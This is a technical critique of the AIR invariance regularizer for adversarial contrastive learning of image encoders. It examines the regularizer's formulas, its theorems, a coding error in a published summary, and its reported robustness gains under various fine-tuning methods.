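Here $\epsilon$ is the attack limit. Xu and colleagues also use a natural version without an attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIR}}(0) = \sum_k a_k^i \log (a_k^i / a_k^j)$, in which $a$ compares the original image with its unattacked copy. The full training objective over the dataset is

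$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{x} \ell_{\mathrm{ACL}}(x;\theta) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIR}}(0) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIR}}(\epsilon)$$

The trainer computes all three parts on each batch. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 0.5 in the main experiments. AIR reuses the attacked copies that ACL has already made, so the only new input is the representation of the unaltered image.

With equal weights, AIR's adversarial term has much less influence than its natural term. Without an attack, each copy agrees perfectly with itself, so $b$ is $1/\beta$ for every image. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero in the general formula therefore gives the natural term divided by $\beta$, which is 512 in most of the experiments. The adversarial term is similarly small with an attack if the agreement is spread fairly evenly across the images, because the factors in front of its logarithms then add up to about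 1/512, compared with 1 for the natural term. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's ablation, in which the adversarial term accounts for most of the gain in robust accuracy.

### A different penalty from ReLIC's

Xu and colleagues call the natural term standard invariant regularization (SIR), credit it to Mitrovic and colleagues, and describe it as "the same formulation". But the two formulas differ. For each image $x_i$, Mitrovic and colleagues calculate a probability for every image $x_m$ in the comparison set:

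$$p(m \mid x_i) \propto e^{\phi(x_i,\, x_m)/t}$$

Here $\phi$ measures the similarity between an altered copy of $x_i$ and an altered copy of $x_m$. The probabilities for each $x_i$ add up to 1 over all the candidates, most of which are other images. For each image separately, ReLIC penalizes changes in this distribution when the alterations change. SIR uses a single distribution for the whole batch, which includes only matched pairs.

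The difference matters even with two images. Suppose each image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy under both alterations, but its similarity to the other image's copy is 0.1 under one alteration and 0.5 under the other. This change of style makes the two images easier to confuse. SIR uses only the 0.9s, so all the shares are 0.5 and the penalty is zero. ReLIC also uses the similarities between different images, so its probability of the correct match falls from 0.83 to 0.69, and each image incurs a penalty of 0.05 to 0.06.

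Results with SIR therefore don't test ReLIC's penalty. The theory also has a gap. The refinement theorem requires the probability of each proxy label, given an image, to stay the same across styles. ReLIC's penalty acts directly on that probability, but the shares in SIR and AIR are distributions over images and don't determine it.

### Testing the theorems

Theorem 1 of the AIR paper is meant to justify the causal graph. It states that minimizing the ACL loss is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the proxy label given the natural image and given the attacked one. In the proof, each copy's proxy label identifies its partner among the other copies in the batch, so the contrastive loss is a sum of negative logarithms of these probabilities. One line of the proof then replaces the sum of logarithms with a sum of the probabilities.

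This would be harmless for a single probability, because a larger number has a larger logarithm, but with several it can change which encoder is best. Suppose one encoder gives two copies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.45. The first has the higher sum, 1.0 against 0.95, but it also has the higher loss, 2.41 against 1.49, because the contrastive loss penalizes a low probability on one copy much more heavily than the sum does. Multiplying the probabilities instead would fix the theorem, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. AIR's formula doesn't depend on the theorem, so the mistake doesn't affect the method.

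A more serious problem is that the products $a_k b_k$ don't add up to 1. A true Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, is never negative, and is zero only when they are equal. The natural term has these properties. The adversarial term doesn't, as a batch of two images shows:

| Shares $a$; $b$ under alteration $i$ | Shares $a$; $b$ under alteration $j$ | Products under $i$ | Products under $j$ | AIR |
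|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1); (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1); (0.1, 0.9) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.09 | +0.51 |
| (0.9, 0.1); (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9); (0.9, 0.1) | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0 |

The top row is exactly invariant and scores zero. The next row is far from invariant and scores lower, at $2 \times 0.09 \times \log(0.09/0.25) \approx -0.18$, so minimizing AIR on that batch would favor it.

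Picking the two alterations at random during training largely fixes this, because the reverse order is just as likely. In the reverse order, the same shares give a score of +0.51, which brings the average to +0.16. In general, the average over both orders is never negative and is zero only when the products match.

Averaging doesn't help with the bottom row. The products there match exactly, so AIR is zero in either order, even though the alteration completely changes both $a$ and $b$. Proposition 3 states that AIR "implicitly enforces" two criteria, that $a$ doesn't depend on style and that $b$ doesn't either. In the proof, Xu and colleagues split AIR into a part with the logarithm of $a_k^i/a_k^j$ and a part with the logarithm of $b_k^i/b_k^j$, and note that a direct penalty on the two criteria would contain the same logarithms. The remaining difference is that AIR multiplies each part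 by an extra factor, which they call a calibration term. Since an encoder can bring AIR to zero while violating both criteria, "implicitly enforces" has to mean something like "tends to encourage".

Without the calibration terms, AIR would be the sum of two true divergences and would be zero only if both criteria held. That would be a stronger guarantee, but Xu and colleagues kept the terms because removing them lowered robust accuracy slightly, by 0.08 to 0.29 points.

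Proposition 4 extends style invariance from the proxy label to the labels of later tasks. It assumes that the proxy label refines the later task's labels and that the attacked image in that task, $\tilde{x}_t$, lies within the attack limit around $x$. If the probability of the proxy label given an attacked image doesn't depend on style, neither does the probability of the task's label given $\tilde{x}_t$. The proof is the same averaging argument as in Mitrovic and colleagues' paper.

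The proof makes the demanding assumption that the encoder is invariant for every image within the attack limit, whereas AIR trains on the one that PGD found by raising the contrastive loss. An attacker in the later task will try to raise the classification loss, which will usually lead to a different image. Transfer to another dataset is even harder to justify, because an STL-10 photograph is almost certainly not within 8/255 of any CIFAR-10 training image. The proposition can cover STL-10 only if the encoder is already invariant around images it was not trained on, which is close to assuming the result.

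Even where it applies, the proposition concerns consistency, not correctness. A classifier satisfies it even if an attack fools the classifier in the same way on every crop of a picture. Xu and colleagues write only that style independence "perhaps helps to enhance the robustness" on later tasks, which has to be tested empirically.

### The code in the 2024 summary

Zhang and Xu's summary for ICLR Blogposts includes code for the AIR loss. The code confirms the reading of the softmaxes above. It takes the similarities between all pairs, keeps only the diagonal, where each image is compared with its own copy, and applies the softmax to those values.

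The code also contains an error. It calculates the divergence with PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div*, a ready-made function whose first argument has to be the logarithms of probabilities. The printed code passes the probabilities themselves, in both the natural and the adversarial term. Write $p_k$ for the values under alteration $i$ and $q_k$ for those under alteration $j$. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, which gives the function's arithmetic, the code then computes

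$$\sum_k q_k\,(\log q_k - p_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_k q_k\,(\log q_k - \log p_k)$$

The corrected version would still have the two alterations in the opposite order from the paper's formula, but the order doesn't matter because the alterations are random.

The missing logarithm changes what training minimizes. In a batch of 512, a typical share $p_k$ is about 0.002, so subtracting it has almost no effect. The natural term becomes roughly $\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, which is lowest when every image has the same share. The two alterations swap roles at random, so training pushes both sets of shares towards evenness. Even shares are also invariant, so the printed loss can still promote invariance, but it also penalizes uneven shares that are the same under both alterations. If half the images had twice the share of the others under both alterations, the true divergence would be zero,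 but the printed loss would be 0.06 higher than with even shares.

In the adversarial term, $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the products of shares, and the error has a different effect. For numbers this small, $q \log q$ falls as $q$ grows, so larger products lower the printed loss. The sum of the products grows when the same images have large shares in both $a$ and $b$. The term therefore favours uneven shares, opposing the natural term, but its effect is much weaker.

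The error is in the summary's code, but the paper's experiments may have used different code. Xu and colleagues published their code in a separate repository, and the measured accuracies result from whatever loss that code computed.

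## How much transferable robustness the regularizer adds

Xu and colleagues' encoders beat the baselines in nearly every test, whatever loss their code computed. In the main experiments, they pre-trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs, adding AIR to either ACL or DynACL and giving each AIR term a weight of 0.5. For most of the baselines, they downloaded the weights that ACL's and DynACL's developers had released. They fine-tuned each encoder three times and reported the median. The table shows a selection of the results as pairs of accuracies, without and with AIR.

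| Pre-training data | Task | Base method | Robust, standard linear (%) | Standard, standard linear (%) | Robust, adversarial full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | ACL | 37.39 / 38.89 | 78.27 / 80.03 | 49.42 / 49.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 45.05 / 45.17 | 75.39 / 78.08 | 50.52 / 50.60 |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | DynACL | 46.49 / 47.66 | 69.59 / 72.30 | 45.64 / 48.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ACL | 25.41 / 28.00 | 56.53 / 61.91 | 32.66 / 34.26 |
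| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | DynACL | 28.52 / 29.88 | 52.45 / 54.59 | 35.25 / 35.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | DynACL | 23.17 / 23.24 | 47.54 / 48.20 | 31.17 / 31.42 |

The paper has 14 comparisons like these, six within one dataset and eight across datasets. AIR raises both robust and standard accuracy in all 14, with all three kinds of fine-tuning. The average gains are 1.0 point in robust accuracy and 3.0 in standard accuracy with standard linear fine-tuning, 1.2 and 4.5 with adversarial linear fine-tuning, and 0.8 and 0.7 with full fine-tuning. For comparison, Luo and colleagues report that DynACL, with its post-processing stage, improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.84 points.

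AIR's gain in standard accuracy probably explains much of its gain in robust accuracy. An image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack also counts as wrong under attack, so a more accurate classifier has more images that can stay correct. With standard linear fine-tuning, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack averages 46% without AIR and 45% with it, so by this measure AIR doesn't make correct answers harder to overturn. The share falls with AIR in eight of the 14 comparisons and rises in six.

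AIR also does little to close the gap between datasets, which was its purpose, because it helps about as much on the pre-training dataset as on new ones. Without AIR, an encoder pre-trained on a different dataset scores on average 14.8 points lower in robust accuracy than one pre-trained on the task's own dataset. With AIR, the average gap is 14.7 points. For ACL transferred from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, the gap shrinks from 10.4 to 8.9 points, but for DynACL transferred from CIFAR-100 to STL-10, it grows from 23.3 to 24.4.

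### Common corruptions

Style independence should help most with changes such as blur and fog, and ReLIC's results on corrupted ImageNet images partly motivated AIR. On CIFAR-10-C, with standard linear fine-tuning, AIR raises ACL's accuracy by 2.0 points at the mildest severity and by 1.5 at the highest. These gains are close to the 1.76 points it adds on clean images.

The gain from adding AIR to DynACL shrinks as the corruption gets worse, from 2.7 points at the mildest severity to 0.8 at the worst. AIR therefore increases the loss in accuracy between clean and badly corrupted images from 12.9 to 14.8 points. It improves accuracy on each of the 15 corruptions, but accuracy is still very low on two of them. At the worst severity, it is 30.16% in fog and 18.21% at low contrast, compared with 10% for guessing.

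Xu and colleagues write that AIR "consistently" improves accuracy under corruptions and under different attacks, but there are exceptions. When a DynACL encoder moves from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with adversarial linear fine-tuning, AIR lowers accuracy on corrupted images by 1.4, 2.2 and 2.3 points at the three severities tested. The baseline figures there look odd, because accuracy is higher on mildly corrupted images (56.31%) than on clean ones (56.09%). Two other losses are small. AIR lowers DynACL's score on CIFAR-100-C by 0.02 points at the worst severity with the same fine-tuning. It also lowers ACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.18% to 40.98% under one self-tuning version of PGD.

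### Larger images, other networks and other base methods

The comparison on Imagenette is cleaner than those in the main experiments because Xu and colleagues pre-trained both DynACL and DynACL with AIR themselves, as no released weights existed. They used 256-by-256-pixel images. With standard linear fine-tuning, AIR raised robust accuracy from 57.15% to 58.34% with a ResNet-18 and from 58.98% to 60.10% with a ResNet-50. Standard accuracy rose by about the same amount. These experiments test AIR on larger images but not on a larger dataset. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AIR does not make ACL more efficient, and they left combining it with RCS to future work.

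Larger networks also benefit on CIFAR-10. AIR adds 0.55 points to DynACL's robust accuracy with a ResNet-34 and 0.63 with a ResNet-50. It adds 2.73 with a WideResNet-28-10, but that network reaches 43.86%, less than the much smaller ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller batch size, which they had to cut from 512 to 128 to fit the network into memory.

AIR adds less to more elaborate methods. It adds 0.66 points to AdvCL and 0.16 to A-InfoNCE, a 2022 variant of AdvCL that treats attacked copies as weaker partners or harder negatives. It adds 0.5 to 0.7 points on the three datasets to DynACL++, which already includes the clustering stage. AIR also helps a little when labels are scarce. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, it raises robust accuracy from 45.63% to 45.97% with ACL and from 45.78% to 46.25% with DynACL.

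### Which term produces the gain

To separate the effects of the two AIR terms, Xu and colleagues trained ACL on CIFAR-10 with different weights $\lambda_1$ for the natural term and $\lambda_2$ for the adversarial term. Each cell gives robust accuracy, then standard accuracy, after standard linear fine-tuning.

| | $\lambda_1 = 0$ | $\lambda_1 = 0.25$ | $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ | $\lambda_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
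| $\lambda_2 = 0$ | 37.39 / 78.27 | 37.55 / 78.53 | 37.51 / 78.97 | 37.04 / 79.17 |
| $\lambda_2 = 0.25$ | 38.61 / 79.48 | 38.70 / 79.53 | 38.63 / 79.72 | 38.24 / 79.64 |
| $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ | 38.70 / 79.96 | 38.79 / 79.65 | 38.89 / 80.03 | 38.39 / 80.09 |
| $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 38.76 / 79.81 | 38.73 / 79.76 | 38.82 / 80.08 | 38.77 / 79.83 |

Most of AIR's gain comes from the adversarial term, which is new in this paper. At a weight of 0.5, that term alone adds 1.31 of the 1.50 points of robust accuracy and 1.69 of the 1.76 points of standard accuracy. The natural term alone adds 0.12 points of robust accuracy at that weight and lowers robust accuracy by 0.35 points at a weight of 1.

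A weight of 0.25 on the adversarial term already adds 1.22 points, and raising the weight to 1 adds only another 0.15. This makes the gain even harder to reconcile with how small the term is in the paper's formula.

The grid also helps with a weakness in the main results. Their standard deviations are small, from 0.02 to 0.29 points for robust accuracy, but they measure only the variation from repeatedly fine-tuning the same encoder. We can use them to judge whether one encoder is better than another, but not whether repeating the pre-training would give the same result. DynACL's gain of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 could easily come from chance in pre-training.

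Each combination of weights in the grid needed its own pre-training run. The four encoders without the adversarial term score between 37.04% and 37.55%, and the 12 with it score between 38.24% and 38.89%. The two groups don't overlap and their averages differ by 1.3 points, which is good evidence of a gain over ACL on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues trained three of the four encoders without the adversarial term themselves, and those scored about the same as the released baseline weights, which suggests that the released weights are not unusually weak.

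They set both weights to 0.5 because that gave the highest test accuracy in this grid. Choosing the weights this way makes AIR look slightly better, as 38.89% is 0.2 points above the average of the 12 runs.

### Two scores for the same baseline

In the RCS experiments, Xu and colleagues scored plain ACL at 39.19% on CIFAR-10, 1.80 points above the AIR paper's figure for ACL and 0.30 points above its figure for ACL with AIR. The two papers shared the released weights and DynACL's fine-tuning code.

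Other figures in the two papers agree closely. Both report 45.05% for DynACL on CIFAR-10. With adversarial linear fine-tuning, ACL scores 40.56% in the RCS paper and 40.61% in the AIR paper, and AIR scores about 0.8 points higher than either. The conflict therefore seems limited to how the team fine-tuned or tested ACL with a standard linear classifier. If a different setting raised ACL's score in the RCS paper, it would probably have raised the score with AIR too. Neither paper describes a different setting, though, so the headline gain of 1.50 points is less certain than its error bars suggest.

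The two papers also report different results for ACL without AIR on STL-10. The AIR paper gives 35.80% robust and 67.90% standard accuracy, while the RCS paper gives 33.21% and 71.16%. Neither paper lists released weights for ACL on STL-10, so these figures probably come from the team's own pre-training. Robust accuracy differs by 2.59 points between the papers, more than twice the 1.14 points that AIR adds to ACL on STL-10.

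### AutoLoRa and the effect of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning settings also affect how large AIR's advantage looks. Xu and colleagues noticed that transfer results depended on choices such as the learning rate, so they repeated some tests with their own automated method. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) found that in ordinary robust fine-tuning, which trains one network on natural and attacked images together, the two kinds of image often pull the encoder's weights in very different directions, which makes training unstable.

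AutoLoRa gives the natural images a separate path. It adds a correction to the encoder's weights on that path only, as the product of two thin matrices. A full 512-by-512 matrix has 262,144 entries, for example, but a product of a 512-by-8 and an 8-by-512 matrix needs only 8,192. Errors on natural images update this small branch and the classifier, while the encoder learns only from attacked images. With $f$ for the network, $g$ for the same network with the branch added, and $s$ for the accuracy of $g$ on the natural training images, the default loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

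$$(1-s)\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(g(x), y) + s\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(\tilde{x}), y) + 6s\,\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(\tilde{x}), g(x))$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked image and $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The last term uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence to pull the network's prediction on the attacked image towards the branch's prediction on the natural one. At $s = 0.5$ the three weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 3, and at $s = 0.9$ they are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. The branch therefore learns to classify natural images first, and its predictions influence the encoder more as it improves. After training, the user discards the branch, so it doesn't slow down the finished classifier.

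AutoLoRa also sets the learning rate automatically, halving it at certain checkpoints according to rules adapted from AutoAttack's step-size control. As printed, one rule halves the rate unless robust accuracy has fallen in more than three quarters of the epochs since the last checkpoint. That would slow down training that is going well, so the inequality is probably reversed.

Xu and colleagues tested AutoLoRa on six datasets with two networks pre-trained on ImageNet using supervised adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it beat TWINS, the strongest earlier method, in all 12 comparisons, by 0.27 to 3.03 points. With the smaller network, its standard accuracy was slightly lower than TWINS's on all six datasets.

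They also varied the attack limit used in pre-training, which shows how far good fine-tuning can replace robust pre-training. On CIFAR-100, a naturally pre-trained network reached 13.33% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD with ordinary robust fine-tuning and 27.21% with AutoLoRa. A network robustly pre-trained at the full limit of 8/255 reached 31.44% and 33.31% respectively, so AutoLoRa cut the benefit of robust pre-training from 18 points to 6. On a texture dataset with only 2,760 training images, the benefit was 18 points with both methods.

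In the AIR paper, Xu and colleagues used AutoLoRa to transfer DynACL models, trained with and without AIR, to STL-10. The table shows how much higher robust accuracy was with AIR.

| Pre-training data | Fine-tuning | AIR's lead, ordinary settings (points) | AIR's lead, AutoLoRa (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard linear | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial linear | 2.11 | 0.31 |
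| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial full | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard linear | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial linear | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial full | 0.25 | 0.32 |

With AutoLoRa, AIR's average lead in robust accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.25 points. In transfer from CIFAR-10 with standard linear fine-tuning, AutoLoRa raises DynACL's robust accuracy from 28.52% to 29.68%, but the encoder with AIR drops from 29.88% to 29.75%. Most of AIR's advantage there seems to come from fine-tuning settings that suited it better. Its lead in standard accuracy in that test grows slightly, from 2.14 to 2.29 points. In transfer from CIFAR-100 with adversarial linear fine-tuning, however, AIR goes from 2.85 points ahead in standard accuracy to 2.72 points behind.

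Several entries in the paper's own list of improvements from AutoLoRa don't match its other results. For the first of these tests, the list shows gains of 0.51 points for DynACL and 0.11 for DynACL with AIR, but the scores above give a gain of 1.16 and a loss of 0.13. If the listed gains were correct, the ordinary scores would be 29.17% and 29.64%, and AIR would lead by only 0.47 points before AutoLoRa. The listed gains may come from an earlier set of experiments. AIR's lead under AutoLoRa is 0.07 points on either set of numbers.

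### The RobustSSL leaderboard

In their 2024 summary for ICLR Blogposts, Zhang and Xu write that AIR ranks first on RobustSSL, a public leaderboard for robust encoders trained without labels. The leaderboard uses the same three kinds of fine-tuning as the AIR paper and reports standard accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and average accuracy over five severities of common corruption. Entrants can use AutoLoRa or choose the fine-tuning settings for each encoder themselves.

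Xu, AIR's co-first author, runs the leaderboard on which AIR came first, so the ranking is not an independent assessment. The benchmark's code is in Xu's personal GitHub account, GodXuxilie.

### Later ways of making encoders robust

ACL and AIR train an encoder to be robust from the start, which takes a lot of compute when the encoder is large. Fine-tuning an already trained encoder on attacked images takes less. Many of these encoders come from models capable of zero-shot classification, which means they can classify images from a new dataset without any training on it. The aim is to add robustness while keeping that ability.

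*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) takes this approach. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on CIFAR-100 and tested it on 16 datasets, 15 of them without further training. AIR tested transfer on only three datasets, but against a much stronger attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, compared with 1 out of 255 here. The robust accuracies are therefore not comparable.

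In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) fine-tune visual encoders without labels. They point out that earlier adversarial fine-tuning is often unstable at the start and loses too much accuracy on clean images. Their method trains for robustness while constraining the encoder's representations to stay within a certain distance of a reference. They report much better zero-shot robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. AIR has no such constraint because it trains an encoder from scratch and has no earlier representation to preserve.

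*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (ICCV 2025) compared seven encoders trained without labels to one trained with labels. The encoders trained without labels were generally more robust on ImageNet, and also on other datasets when only a linear classifier was trained on top. The paper also covered object detection and segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. AIR's experiments cover only the classification of whole images, so they don't show whether its gains would carry over to detection or segmentation.
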